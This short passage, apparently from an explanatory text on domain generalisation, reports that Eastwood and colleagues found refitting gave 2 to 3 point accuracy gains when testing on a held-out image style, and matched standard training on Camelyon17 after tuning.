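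Gains on real images were smaller. Eastwood and colleagues trained on three of four kinds of picture (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested on the fourth. Refitting raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points in each case. On Camelyon17, refitting did about as well as standard training after they tuned both.
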